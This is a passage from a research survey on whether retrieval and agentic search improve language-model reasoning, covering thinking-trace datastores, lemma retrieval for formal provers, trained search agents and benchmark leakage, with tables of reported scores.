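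They also tried a model that had probably already trained on versions of the Nemotron collection. With 30 attempts, procedures raised its AIME 2024 score from 69.2% with selection alone to 70.8%, but lowered its GPQA-Diamond score from 54.8% to 53.4%. Its programming score barely changed. Training on worked solutions may therefore largely replace retrieving them, but Nvidia has not disclosed exactly what the model trained on, so this comparison is loose.

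### Retrieving thinking traces

Arabzadeh and colleagues kept the search simple and varied only the contents of the datastore. Their main datastore starts from 59,000 problems, about 53,000 of them in mathematics, with thinking traces from an older Google reasoning model, Gemini 2 Thinking. A dense retriever searches once with the test question and returns three entries, which go into the prompt as examples.

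They stored the traces whole, cut into pieces of 512 tokens, and in three rewritten forms. One stored problem says that when *n* coins are flipped, the probability that at most one shows tails is 3/16, and asks for *n*. The original trace takes 3,867 tokens to reach the answer, 5. A small model rewrote it in three ways:

- The first, called Struct, gives the steps in 391 tokens. Write the probability as (1 + *n*)/2ⁿ, set it equal to 3/16, try whole numbers, and check that no other value works.
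- Semantic takes 526 tokens and condenses the solution in stages down to one idea, which is to turn the condition into an equation and search the whole numbers.
- Reflect lists likely mistakes in 630 tokens, such as forgetting that exactly one tail can come up in *n* different ways.

Rewriting the whole collection in all three forms cost $64.74. The table gives the percentage of the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 that each model solved.

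| Text in the prompt | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| CompactDS passages | 88.3 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
| GitHub passages | 91.7 | 76.7 | 60.0 |
| Final outputs without the thinking | 81.7 | 83.3 | 68.3 |
| Whole traces | 86.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Pieces of traces | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Struct | 91.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 |
| Reflect | 93.3 | 81.7 | 76.7 |
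| Semantic | 88.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

GPT-5's best result, 93.3%, is four problems better than its score without retrieval but only one better than its score with passages from GitHub, which is weak evidence that it needs traces rather than documents. A different form of trace was best for each model, so the best scores also overstate what someone would get if they had to choose a form in advance. Arabzadeh and colleagues describe the AIME scores as averages of eight attempts per problem, but every score equals a whole number of problems out of 60. Such averages would almost never produce this, so the scores probably rest on one answer per problem and are noisier than they appear.

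Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 32 problems solved to 50, a gain much too large to be chance. Retrieving pieces of traces also beat retrieving final outputs by 10 to 12 points for GPT-5 and Gemini, though only by one problem for gpt-oss-120b. This suggests that the working itself contains useful information.

The advantage mostly disappeared outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, the best set of traces beat the best set of documents by at most 2.5 points, and for some models the two tied. On LiveCodeBench, final outputs raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 45.1% to 56.4%, while pieces of traces raised it only to 48.0%. A finished program may be more useful for a programming problem than the thinking that led to it.

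Advice on method can also interfere with programming. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models on problems about networks of points and connections, and gave them retrieved descriptions of algorithms. When the models had to write a program, their scores rose on one group of tasks but fell by a relative 5–8% overall. The paper suggests this happened because the descriptions contain concrete implementation instructions, which the model then has to fit into its own program.

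### Better reasoning, or finishing in time?

Part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain could also come from retrieval helping it finish within the token limit. Arabzadeh and colleagues limited every answer to 16,000 tokens, half of what Wu and colleagues allowed. Arabzadeh and colleagues illustrate their method with an AIME problem about sets of integers with exactly 4040 cousins. Without retrieval, the model started correctly but failed all eight times because every attempt broke off mid-sentence before reaching an answer. With three Reflect entries in the prompt, seven of eight attempts were correct.

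Those entries contain little relevant to the problem. The shortened versions that Arabzadeh and colleagues reproduce contain warnings about flawed existence proofs and careless assumptions about infinite sets, but not the rule for counting cousins that solves the problem. The model derived that rule itself. It may already have been able to solve the problem but run out of room without the examples, which may have led it to write more compactly.

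The scores of gpt-oss-120b also suggest that the limit lowered models' scores. In *Lost in the Noise*, it scored 93.0% on AIME 2025 with no added text. Here it scored 78.3% on the 2025 and 2026 problems together. If it did equally well on the 2025 problems here, it solved only about 19 of the 30 from 2026. That year's test may have been much harder, but a tight limit would also lower the score.

Two observations count against this explanation. Random passages left Gemini 2.5 Flash's score unchanged at 53.3%, so if the traces shortened its working, they did so through their content or style. The rewritten traces also increased Gemini's average cost per question across the three benchmarks, so it probably did not write less overall, though it could have done so on AIME, where long working matters most. They lowered GPT-5's average cost by 15%, from 1.22 to 1.04 cents, despite the longer prompt,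 so GPT-5 must have written less.

Raising the limit to, say, 64,000 tokens would settle much of this. If the model without retrieval then catches up, the traces helped mostly by saving space, and if the gap remains, they provided something that extra space does not. Reporting how many attempts were cut off in each condition would also help. To separate method from style, the experimenters could also retrieve tidy solutions to unrelated problems, which would show the model the same compact way of writing but not how to solve the problem. Finishing within a limit is valuable to anyone paying by the token, but it doesn't show that the model can solve problems that were previously out of reach.

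The best evidence that the limit does not explain everything comes from smaller models, most of which don't write long traces. Arabzadeh and colleagues tested four of them on MATH. Struct entries raised Llama 3.1 8B from 45.9% to 53.5%, Qwen2.5 32B from 73.6% to 80.4%, and two models specialized in mathematics by 9 and 14 points. Unedited pieces of traces helped two of the models slightly and hurt the other two. These older problems are easier to find online than recent AIME problems, so leaks are harder to rule out. Documents helped Llama 3.1 8B, the only model both groups tested, about as much as Struct entries did. CompactDS raised its score on Lyu and colleagues' MATH questions by nine points.

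### Lemmas for proofs that a computer checks

Tests that score only the final answer can reward a model for a guess or a faulty argument. Formal proofs avoid this. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Its main library, Mathlib, contains over 100,000 checked definitions and theorems. A prover can use them in new proofs, but only if it finds the ones it needs. A lemma is a theorem used to prove another.

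*LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope et al., 2023) introduced ReProver, the first retrieval-augmented language model for proving theorems. A proof in Lean consists of commands called tactics, each of which turns the current goal into simpler goals. Suppose the theorem is that the greatest common divisor of *n* and *n*, written gcd(*n*, *n*), is *n*. If *n* is not zero, the definition turns gcd(*n*, *n*) into gcd(*n* mod *n*, *n*), where "mod" means the remainder after division. The library contains a lemma that *n* mod *n* is 0 and another that gcd(0, *n*) is *n*, and applying both finishes the proof.

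ReProver searches the library at every step, using the current goal as the query. Its retriever works like the one by Karpukhin and colleagues and was trained on lemmas that people had used in proofs. It considers only lemmas that the theorem's file can refer to, on average 33,000 out of 130,000, which also prevents circular proofs. A model with 299 million weights then writes the next tactic using the goal and the retrieved lemmas.

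ReProver proved 51.2% of the test theorems, compared with 47.6% for a similar model without retrieval. Yang and colleagues also made a harder test, in which every proof relies on at least one lemma that no training proof had used. On that test, ReProver proved 26.3% of the theorems and the model without retrieval proved 23.2%. The retriever still had much room for improvement, since the ten lemmas it ranked highest on the harder test included only 27.6% of the needed ones.

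*Rango* (2024) compares retrieving lemmas, which are facts, with retrieving proofs of similar theorems, which are worked solutions. It uses theorems from software projects written in Coq, another proof assistant. At each step of a proof, Rango looks for lemmas and for earlier proofs in the same project that passed through a similar goal. The researchers trained four separate versions of the model, which retrieved lemmas, proofs, both or neither, and tested them on the same 500 theorems.

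| Retrieved text | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Lemmas and proofs | 30.0% |
| Proofs only | 29.0% |
| Lemmas only | 20.4% |
| Neither | 18.6% |

Retrieved proofs added more than ten points and lemmas only one or two, but this advantage may come more from repetition than from reasoning. Programmers and mathematicians often write several similar theorems in a row and prove them in nearly the same way, a pattern that Yang and colleagues also found in Lean's library. On the full set of 10,396 theorems, the model proved 32.0% with Rango's search and 31.3% with the lines just before each theorem in place of that search. Replacing BM25 with vectors from CodeBERT, a model trained on code, lowered the share proved from 32.0% to 22.0%, which fits a task in which the best example is often a near copy.

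*Rango* also supports the finding that training can replace some retrieval. The researchers trained the four versions again on other files from the same projects as the test theorems. On a second sample of 500 theorems, the share proved rose from 17.8% to 25.4% for the version without retrieval and from 32.0% to 36.8% for the full system.

Another prover, LEGO-Prover, saves lemmas it proves so that it can use them on later problems. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) disputes that this reuse accounts for most of the prover's gains, and tests this by blocking reuse across problems. Researchers need such a control for any growing datastore, because the system also spends extra computation producing the results it stores.

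Lemmas matter more in harder mathematics, where the right one can replace pages of argument. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun et al., 2026) gives the example of proving that, for any prime *p*, the polynomial (*x*ᵖ − 1)/(*x* − 1) cannot be factored into smaller polynomials with integer coefficients. The textbook proof substitutes a new variable and applies a criterion for showing that a polynomial does not factor. In Lean, it is enough to know that the expression is a cyclotomic polynomial, because the library already contains a theorem that these do not factor. The Lean proof needs three lemmas from distant parts of the library. A similarity search is unlikely to find the theorem, because the problem shares no vocabulary with it.

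Gao and colleagues' system first has a language model sketch a proof in ordinary words, then searches for a lemma to support each step. A second model discards useless results, and the system then judges whether the library can support the plan. If not, it revises the sketch and searches again, up to three times. To measure the effect of retrieval, they kept the prover fixed (Claude Sonnet 4.5, with eight rounds of correction) and changed only the retriever. They ran the test on FATE-H, a set of 100 graduate-level algebra problems.

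| Retriever | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| LeanStateSearch | 7 |
| Lean Finder | 12 |
| LeanSearch v2, single search | 14 |
| INF-X-Retriever | 16 |
| LeanSearch v2, with proof sketches | 20 |

These results come closest to showing that outside text lets a model complete arguments it otherwise could not, since nobody can guess a proof that passes the checker. The size of the effect is less certain because the best system uses extra computation for planning, while the version without retrieval has no planning stage. Planning doesn't seem to explain the whole gain, since a single search with no sketch already raised the total from 4 to 14. On 50 theorems recently added to Mathlib, the best system proved 7 and the version without retrieval proved 2.

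Gains on easier problems are smaller. *REAL-Prover* (2025) trained the same prover with and without retrieved lemmas, and the version with lemmas did better on two sets of university-level problems. *Lean Finder* (2025) reports modest but consistent improvements on two benchmarks from adding six to ten retrieved statements to the prompts of existing provers. *Hilbert* (2025) divides the work between a general model that plans and a specialized one that writes proofs. On 244 competition problems, retrieval raised its score from 97.9% to 99.2%, a gain of three problems. On problems that needed splitting into parts, retrieval also cut the text the planning model processed from an average of 4.0 million tokens to 2.3 million. The researchers attribute this to lemmas that simplify proofs and to fewer failures from misremembered theorem names.

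Newer provers make retrieval one of several tools. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) lets the model search Mathlib, run Python programs and check one lemma at a time, in any order, with up to 28 tool calls. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) equips Claude Code, a general coding agent, with a search engine for Lean libraries. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes several other systems that combine retrieval with repeated corrections from the checker, including some that translate whole documents into Lean. It is unclear how much these agents depend on search. Gao and colleagues point out that a capable agent can make up for a weak retriever by rephrasing its query until it finds the lemma, or by proving the lemma itself.

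## Does it help to let the model decide when and what to search?

The Lean agents that rephrase a query until they find the right lemma are an example of agentic search, in which the model decides during its reasoning when to search, what to search for and when to stop. Agentic search helps a lot with multi-hop questions, where one search often can't find everything. The gains on science and mathematics problems are much smaller, and on programming there may be none. A large part of the measured gain on multi-hop questions comes from extra training or longer written reasoning, neither of which requires more searches.

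### Why one search is not enough

*When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses a question about the film that took the Best Picture Oscar for the year when the Berlin Wall came down, and asks for its director. A model that knows the wall fell in 1989 still has to look up the film and then its director. Searching with the whole question will probably return pages about the wall, films set in Berlin, and perhaps the Oscars. The page with the answer, which says that Bruce Beresford directed *Driving Miss Daisy*, need not mention Berlin. The query "Who directed Driving Miss Daisy" would find it easily, but the model can't write that query until it knows which film won.

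Some multi-hop questions are easier to search for because the system can write all its queries at the start. One example in *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) asks whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older, which requires two birth dates. Even so, a search agent in the example looks up the medieval king Henry II of England.

An early mistake can also misdirect every later search. *Driving Miss Daisy* won the award for films of 1989 at a ceremony held in 1990, while *Rain Man* won at the 1989 ceremony. A model that takes 1989 as the year of the ceremony would search for the director of *Rain Man*, easily find Barry Levinson, and give an answer that the scorer marks wrong.

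### Early ways to decide when to search

ReAct (2022) prompts a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searching. IRCoT, from the same year, searches after every sentence of the model's reasoning. According to Guo and colleagues, this raised scores by 15 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions each need two Wikipedia articles. But a reasoning model's thinking trace can run to 12,000–25,000 tokens, so searching after every sentence would take too long.

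Two systems from 2023 search more selectively. FLARE searches when the model gives its next words a low probability, a sign that it is unsure. It needs access to these probabilities, which many companies don't reveal to people who use their models through an API. Self-RAG fine-tunes a model to write special tokens that mark when to search and whether a passage is relevant, so this method requires access to the model's weights.

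### Searching inside a thinking trace

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Search-o1*, found a simple way to add searches to a reasoning model without any training. They used QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of Alibaba's reasoning model, and noticed that it wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times on average while working on a GPQA question. One of their examples asks how many carbon atoms are in the final product of a three-step reaction. The model was unsure of the structure of the starting compound, trans-cinnamaldehyde, and a wrong guess there would spoil the count. Search-o1 works like this:

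1. The prompt tells the model that it can search by writing a query between two special markers.
2. When the closing marker appears, the program pauses the model and sends the query to the Bing search engine.
3. The program downloads the text of the top ten pages.
4. The same model, in a separate run, reads the pages together with the query and the reasoning so far. It writes a short note with the useful information, or a statement that it found none.
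5. The program pastes the note into the thinking trace, and the model continues from there. It can search again, up to a fixed limit.

The separate run in step 4 keeps long web pages out of the trace, where they might distract the model. To test whether this matters, Li and colleagues also ran a simpler agent that adds search results and whole pages directly to the trace. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with QwQ-32B-Preview. Bamboogle is a set of multi-hop questions that Google's search engine had answered incorrectly.

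| Benchmark | Closed-book | One search | Agent, whole pages | Search-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.4 | 34.2 | 43.0 | 45.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.4 | 35.6 | 58.4 | 58.0 |
| MuSiQue | 9.0 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 16.6 |
| Bamboogle | 38.4 | 55.2 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 58.1 | 58.6 | 61.6 | 63.6 |
| MATH-500 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 86.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 33.0 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 33.0 |

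Search-o1 averaged 44.0% over the four multi-hop sets, compared with 33.9% for a single search and 26.8% closed-book. The gain over a single search was largest on 2WikiMultiHopQA and almost zero on Bamboogle. Letting the model choose its own searches did not help on fact questions, as one would expect when a single passage has the answer. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the agent given whole pages averaged 47.8%, and a single search averaged 47.6%.

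The gains on reasoning-intensive problems are small. With Search-o1, the model got 11 more of the 198 GPQA questions right than it did closed-book, 16 more of the 500 MATH problems, and one more of the 30 AIME problems. It solved the same number of the 112 programming problems with Search-o1 as it did closed-book, and ten fewer with a single search. These scores may slightly overstate the benefit of retrieval, because when a method that used retrieval produced no final answer, Li and colleagues substituted the model's closed-book answer. Other researchers dispute the closed-book baseline, and a live web search can find published answers to some of these tests.

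Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, did as well as QwQ on the multi-hop questions. When both models chose their own searches, it averaged 41.9% on the four sets and QwQ averaged 41.8%. But on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-32B scored 74.8% when it chose its own searches, compared with 75.8% closed-book and 82.6% with one search. So an ordinary model can look up a series of facts, but deciding what to look up while solving a mathematics problem seems to be harder.

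### Training a model to search

Prompting alone often doesn't get small models to search well. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried Search-o1's prompting method on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It averaged 20.6% over seven question sets, compared with 30.4% for a single search. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to search.

The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning and could search repeatedly, up to a limit. Each search added three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to the text. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its answer exactly matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues gave no reward for a well-written query or a useful passage, so the model had to learn from the answer reward alone which searches led to right answers.

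To turn rewards into changes in the weights, they mainly used PPO, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning. It adjusts the weights to increase

$$J=\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_{t:\,I_t=1}\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Here *ρ*ₜ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the attempt. *A*ₜ estimates how much better the attempt turned out than expected at that point. Suppose *A*ₜ is 1 and ε is 0.2. Making the token 10% more probable raises its term from 1 to 1.1, and making it 20% more probable raises the term to 1.2. Increasing the probability further doesn't raise the term, because the clip holds the ratio at 1.2. This limits how much one lucky attempt can change the model.

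*I*ₜ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for tokens that came from the search, which leaves retrieved text out of the calculation. Suppose the model writes 150 tokens and its two searches return six passages of 100 words. Those passages make up at least four-fifths of the resulting text. Without *I*ₜ, most of the training after a right answer would push the model to reproduce Wikipedia's wording, which it doesn't need to do. Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model both ways, and it averaged 43.1% with retrieved text left out of the calculation and 34.3% with it included. *R1-Searcher* (2025), a similar method from the same month, also leaves retrieved documents out of the loss.

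With this training, Search-R1 scored 19.6% on MuSiQue and 43.2% on Bamboogle, compared with 5.8% and 20.8% for an untrained model with a single search. The model also searched more often as training went on. A version with 3 billion weights improved less. When Jin and colleagues started from a 3-billion-weight model without instruction training, it scored 4.9% on MuSiQue and 8.8% on Bamboogle, almost the same as a single search. It may not have learned to follow up on its first result.

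### How much of the gain comes from the extra searches?

Jin and colleagues compared a trained model that can search repeatedly with an untrained model that searches once. They also trained a model on the same questions without search, and its average score rose from 18.1% to 27.6%. Training therefore helps even when the model cannot search, as it did in Ma and Hewitt's closed-book experiments.

Sun and colleagues include a fairer baseline, a model that gets the same kind of training but searches only once. They test the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with the same retriever and Wikipedia passages as Jin and colleagues. The table averages the exact-match scores on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle.

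| Method | Searches | Reinforcement learning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | One | No | 17.1 |
| IRCoT | After each sentence | No | 22.7 |
| PyRAG | Planned in a program | No | 30.2 |
| Standard RAG | One | Yes | 27.3 |
| Search-R1 | Model decides | Yes | 32.4 |
| ReSearch | Model decides | Yes | 38.9 |
| PyRAG | Planned in a program | Yes | 39.2 |

Training raised the one-search system's score by 10.2 points, and Search-R1 scored only 5.1 points above that. Two-thirds of Search-R1's lead over the untrained system therefore doesn't depend on repeated searching. These Search-R1 scores match those Jin and colleagues published for the weaker of their two 7-billion-weight versions. The stronger version averaged 36.1%, which would reduce the two-thirds to a little over half. *ReSearch* (2025), which also lets the model decide when to search, scored higher still. Its reward gives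 partial credit for answers that share words with the reference answer, and also depends on whether the model follows the required format.

PyRAG, a system built by Sun and colleagues, suggests that the model doesn't need to decide when to search. One model splits the question into simple subquestions, and another writes a short Python program to answer them. The program can call one function to retrieve passages and another to answer a subquestion from them, and it stores each answer as a variable. For the film question, such a program could store the name of the winning film and insert it into the query about the director. If the program crashes, the model revises it using the error message. If the answer to a subquestion is "unknown", the program retrieves ten passages for it instead of five.

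The program fixes the order of the searches in advance, and only the names in later queries depend on earlier results. Yet even without training, this system outperformed the trained one-search system and came within about two points of Search-R1. For questions like these, much of the benefit seems to come from using one answer in the next query.

The baselines for untrained models are less reliable than they look in the table. On HotpotQA, Jin and colleagues measured 13.3% for IRCoT and Sun and colleagues measured 32.7%, although both used the same size of Qwen2.5, the same collection of Wikipedia passages and the same retriever. Jin and colleagues therefore found that IRCoT did much worse than a single search, while Sun and colleagues found that it did somewhat better. Differences in the prompts may explain this and could easily affect other comparisons too.

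### Searching step by step against having the right text

Letting a model search can work better than giving it all the right passages, even though a search may miss some of them. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 1,186 chemistry questions that each need one to four facts. The models averaged 37.2% closed-book, 69.1% with all the correct passages in the prompt, and 80.9% when they had to search for the passages themselves.

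The questions come from *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which built a network of chemical facts and picked paths through it. One language model wrote a question for each link in a path, and a second model combined these questions into one long question. Each long question was thus built as a chain of lookups, which suits a system that searches one step at a time.

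Astaraki and colleagues' system always searches for the original question first, which returns ten passages. The model then writes down what it has established so far and either asks a new question or gives its final answer. It can search up to five times. At each step it receives the ten newest passages and at most two from each earlier search, so the prompt stays fairly short.

It isn't obvious how searching could give a model better evidence than the correct passages, so the main explanation must be how the models used the passages. When given all the correct passages, ordinary models answered immediately. GPT-4o wrote an average of ten tokens, compared with 449 when it searched. Astaraki and colleagues therefore reran three models with the correct passages and an instruction to reason step by step.

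| Model | Closed-book | Correct passages | Correct passages, reasoning step by step | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 37.5 | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 39.8 | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 |

The instruction closed about four-fifths of the gap for each model, so most of the surprising result comes from writing down intermediate results. A model that has to chain several facts does much better when it does this, and the search system forces it to do so before each new query.

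A gap of about 3 to 4 points (34 to 46 questions) remains. Astaraki and colleagues attribute it to the way searching and reasoning guide each other. They point out that the standard version of Claude wrote more tokens while reasoning over the correct passages (910) than while searching (715), yet did worse. This is good evidence that output length doesn't explain the gap.

But the searching model also received more text. The correct passages average 188 tokens each, so a four-hop question comes with about 750 tokens. Late in a search, the model's prompt contains about 18 passages of up to 220 words each. Some of them may state the answer more plainly or give another name for the compound. A useful control would give the model everything its searches had collected, all at once. If it then did as well as when it searched, the extra text would explain the remaining gap.

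Searching also made some answers worse. Mistral Large scored only 2.7 points higher with search than when it was given the correct passages. It answered 13.8% of the questions correctly only by searching, but missed about 11% that it could answer with the correct passages. On average, the models also gave wrong answers after searching to 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly closed-book. The rate was 2.7% for the standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14.1% for Mistral Large.

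### Finding the answer and still missing it

The dataset lists the facts behind each question, so Astaraki and colleagues could check which ones the searches missed. Among questions that a model had failed closed-book, the models got 77.9% right when the searches found something on every necessary fact and 49.2% right when the searches missed at least one.

In 87.3% of the remaining wrong answers, however, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the text the searches had returned, so missing facts were not the main cause. The model had picked another compound from the same passages, given a vague description, or mixed up several candidates. Further searches would probably not fix many of these errors.

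Similar chemical names caused particular trouble. Sometimes a model began by searching for the wrong family of compounds and continued in that direction. The models correctly answered 30.9% of the questions where this happened, compared with 84.8% of the others. Harder questions probably lead to both more misdirected searches and more wrong answers, so the misdirected searches may account for only part of the difference.

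Models also stopped searching at the wrong time. When they stopped early, without enough evidence, they got 61.5% right. When they kept searching after they had enough, they got 73.2% right, about the same as the 74.2% when they stopped at the right time. So unnecessary searches added time and expense but made little difference to accuracy. GPT-5 was the most likely to stop early. Although the models were instructed to check their answers by searching, GPT-5 stopped after the one compulsory search, without having found all the evidence, on 124 of the 390 multi-hop questions it could answer closed-book.

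### Fewer searches at better moments

Guo and colleagues built a system that decides when a search is worth its cost. They call it REALM-Retrieve, but it has nothing to do with the 2020 REALM. A small classifier divides the thinking trace into steps, each of which completes one inference. After each step, the system estimates how uncertain the model is, using three signals:

- the model's own rating, from 0 to 100, of how confident it is in its current conclusion
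- how well the datastore covers the names mentioned in the step
- whether three alternative continuations of the reasoning agree with each other

A small trained network uses this estimate, the reasoning so far and the earlier searches to decide whether to search. Its training reward is the score for the final answer minus penalties for each search and for the time taken. The reasoning model stays unchanged, so unlike the model in Search-R1, it can't have learned to phrase its answers to suit the scorer.

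For the film question, the model confidently recalled the year the Berlin Wall fell, and the system did not search. It searched after the model named *Driving Miss Daisy* less confidently, and again to find the director. IRCoT ran four searches for the same question, including some for facts the model already knew.

The table shows results on MuSiQue with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the reference answer.

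| Method | F1 | Searches per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 48.7 | 0 | 12.4 |
| One search | 59.4 | 1.0 | 13.2 |
| Search at every step | 62.6 | 4.2 | 21.2 |
| IRCoT | 65.4 | 3.4 | 18.7 |
| Search-R1 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 15.8 |
| REALM-Retrieve | 71.2 | 1.8 | 14.1 |

Searching at every step took 50% longer than REALM-Retrieve and scored almost nine points less. (Its F1 is the published score per search multiplied by the number of searches.) To test whether timing was the reason, Guo and colleagues replaced REALM-Retrieve's uncertainty estimate with random choices, keeping the average at 1.8 searches. The score fell 8.5 points to 62.7, which is good evidence that timing matters on multi-hop questions. REALM-Retrieve's advantage over IRCoT also grew from 3.2 points on two-hop questions to 8.4 on four-hop questions.

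A single search still did better than REALM-Retrieve on 12% of questions, mostly simple two-hop ones. Guo and colleagues studied 847 questions that their system got wrong. In 43%, the datastore lacked the necessary information. In 31%, a search interrupted the model while it was still exploring different approaches, and the results pushed it to settle on one too soon. In the remaining 26%, the query was bad, for example because "Washington" could mean a person or a state.

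### When extra searches add only cost

Few experiments measure accuracy and cost together. *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs* (Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues, 2026) collects comparisons from papers that appeared through May 2026. It uses only comparisons made within a single paper, because scores from different papers depend on different models, datastores and search limits. Most of these comparisons change one part of a system at a time. These are some of the results.

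| Change to the system | Benchmarks | Change in exact match | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2G-RAG: add a model that judges whether the evidence is sufficient | HotpotQA | +15.8 | Not reported |
| S2G-RAG: keep only extracted evidence, not whole passages | HotpotQA | +3.8 | 17.7% less time |
| OThink-SRR1 in place of ReSearch, 7 billion weights | Four question sets | +1.3 (median) | 31% fewer searches, 44% fewer tokens |

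The last row is the clearest case of a model, ReSearch, running many searches it did not need. OThink-SRR1, which condenses the results of each search before the model continues, used almost a third fewer searches than ReSearch and scored about the same on the four question sets, from 0.5 points lower to 1.7 points higher. OThink-SRR1 also has a different training reward, so it's not clear how much of the reduction in searches comes from condensing the results.

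The judge in S2G-RAG made a much bigger difference. After each search, it checks whether the evidence is enough and, if not, describes what is missing. This result fits what Astaraki and colleagues found about models that stop too early, though it comes from one benchmark.

These comparisons show which parts of a search system matter, but not how much search adds to a model's reasoning, because both versions in each comparison can search. Most of the systems also search a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. Poudel and colleagues rate HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue as only moderately dependent on adaptive search, since a system could often fetch all the passages it needs in advance.

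### Browsing the web, and tools other than search

Tests on the live web depend more on choosing the next search well. Poudel and colleagues include BrowseComp in this group, and its questions require long searches through web pages whose clues depend on one another. BrowseComp scores only the final answer, so a correct answer gets full credit even if the model's sources are poor. Web pages also change, and some may reveal the answers, so scores from different months are not strictly comparable.

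Higher scores on such tests don't always come from search alone. BrowseMaster, which Poudel and colleagues cover, combines a model that plans the search with another that writes programs to run searches and process the results. On BrowseComp, adding only the planner raised accuracy by 1.5 points, adding only the programming tools raised it by 5.5, and adding both raised it by 20.5. The planner seems useful mainly when it has a fast way to carry out its plans, which a search engine alone does not provide.

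Poudel and colleagues note that GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, mixes search with tools that don't retrieve evidence, so a higher score may come from running code or reading images. Astaraki and colleagues excluded Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, from their study because its purpose is to test reasoning independently of retrieval. If a model does better on it with "tools", the improvement could come from a Python calculation rather than a web page. To isolate the effect of search, an experimenter would have to run the same model with no tools, with code only, and with code and search, using the same token limit each time.

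## How far can the measured gains be trusted?

Most of the evidence that retrieval helps with reasoning comes from four studies: Lyu et al. on CompactDS, Li et al. on Search-o1, Wu et al. on Reasoning Memory, and Arabzadeh et al. on thinking traces. Chance can't explain their largest gains, but it could explain many of the smaller ones, as could leaked answers or a weak baseline.

### Leaked questions

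A system that retrieves the test question along with its answer can score well without reasoning. Lyu and colleagues measured how much this matters with Google search by testing the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with and without a filter that deletes every paragraph sharing any 13 consecutive words with the question.

| Benchmark | Closed-book | Google, unfiltered | Google, filtered | Gain before filtering | Gain after |
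|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.8 | 46.4 | 42.8 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

The filter lowered scores by at most 3.6 points, but this removed more than half of the gain on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, the loss was only about six questions. Some of the lost gain was probably legitimate, because the filter also deletes harmless text, such as a page that quotes the same law or textbook definition as the question.

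The filter also misses several kinds of leak. A reworded question usually shares no 13-word run with the original, and a formula typed in different notation breaks a run. A question of fewer than 13 words, like the Tolkien one, has no run to match. Because the filter works on paragraphs, it can also delete the question from a web page but keep the solution in the next paragraph.

For CompactDS, Lyu and colleagues used the looser rule, which deletes a paragraph only if its overlap with a question is above 70%. They compared scores before and after filtering on eight of their sources, searched one at a time. Filtering slightly lowered scores on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and AGI Eval, slightly raised them on GPQA, and clearly raised them on MATH. So near-complete copies don't explain the gain on MATH, and Lyu and colleagues suspect that repeated text disrupts the model's written steps. But the comparison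 gives little evidence about the copies that the looser rule leaves in. Running the stricter Google filter on CompactDS would show how much of the gain on MMLU-Pro survives.

Arabzadeh and colleagues set the threshold much lower, at 5%, which removed about 1.8% of their stored problems. Even this can miss an exact copy if the filter compares the question with a whole thinking trace. Their traces average 1,641 words, or 1,629 runs of 13 words, and a 60-word question copied into a trace of that length accounts for only 48 runs, or 2.9%. They also measured how similar in meaning the retrieved text is to the test questions, but this can't show whether copies remain, because a good retriever is supposed to find similar problems. Their AIME problems are better protected because they are newer than the stored ones, but GPQA dates from 2023 and lacks this protection.

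Test answers are harder to keep out of web search results. Wu and colleagues found that many of the pages their search service returned by default contained the answer, so they accepted only pages dated up to the end of 2023. A date limit can fail if the search engine has the wrong date or a site owner has edited an old page. Qwen3-32B gained 18 points from Google on AIME 2025 despite this limit, so someone should check the pages it retrieved for answers. Li and colleagues searched the live web with Bing, and they mention no date limit in their notes on the setup, although MATH had been public for years.

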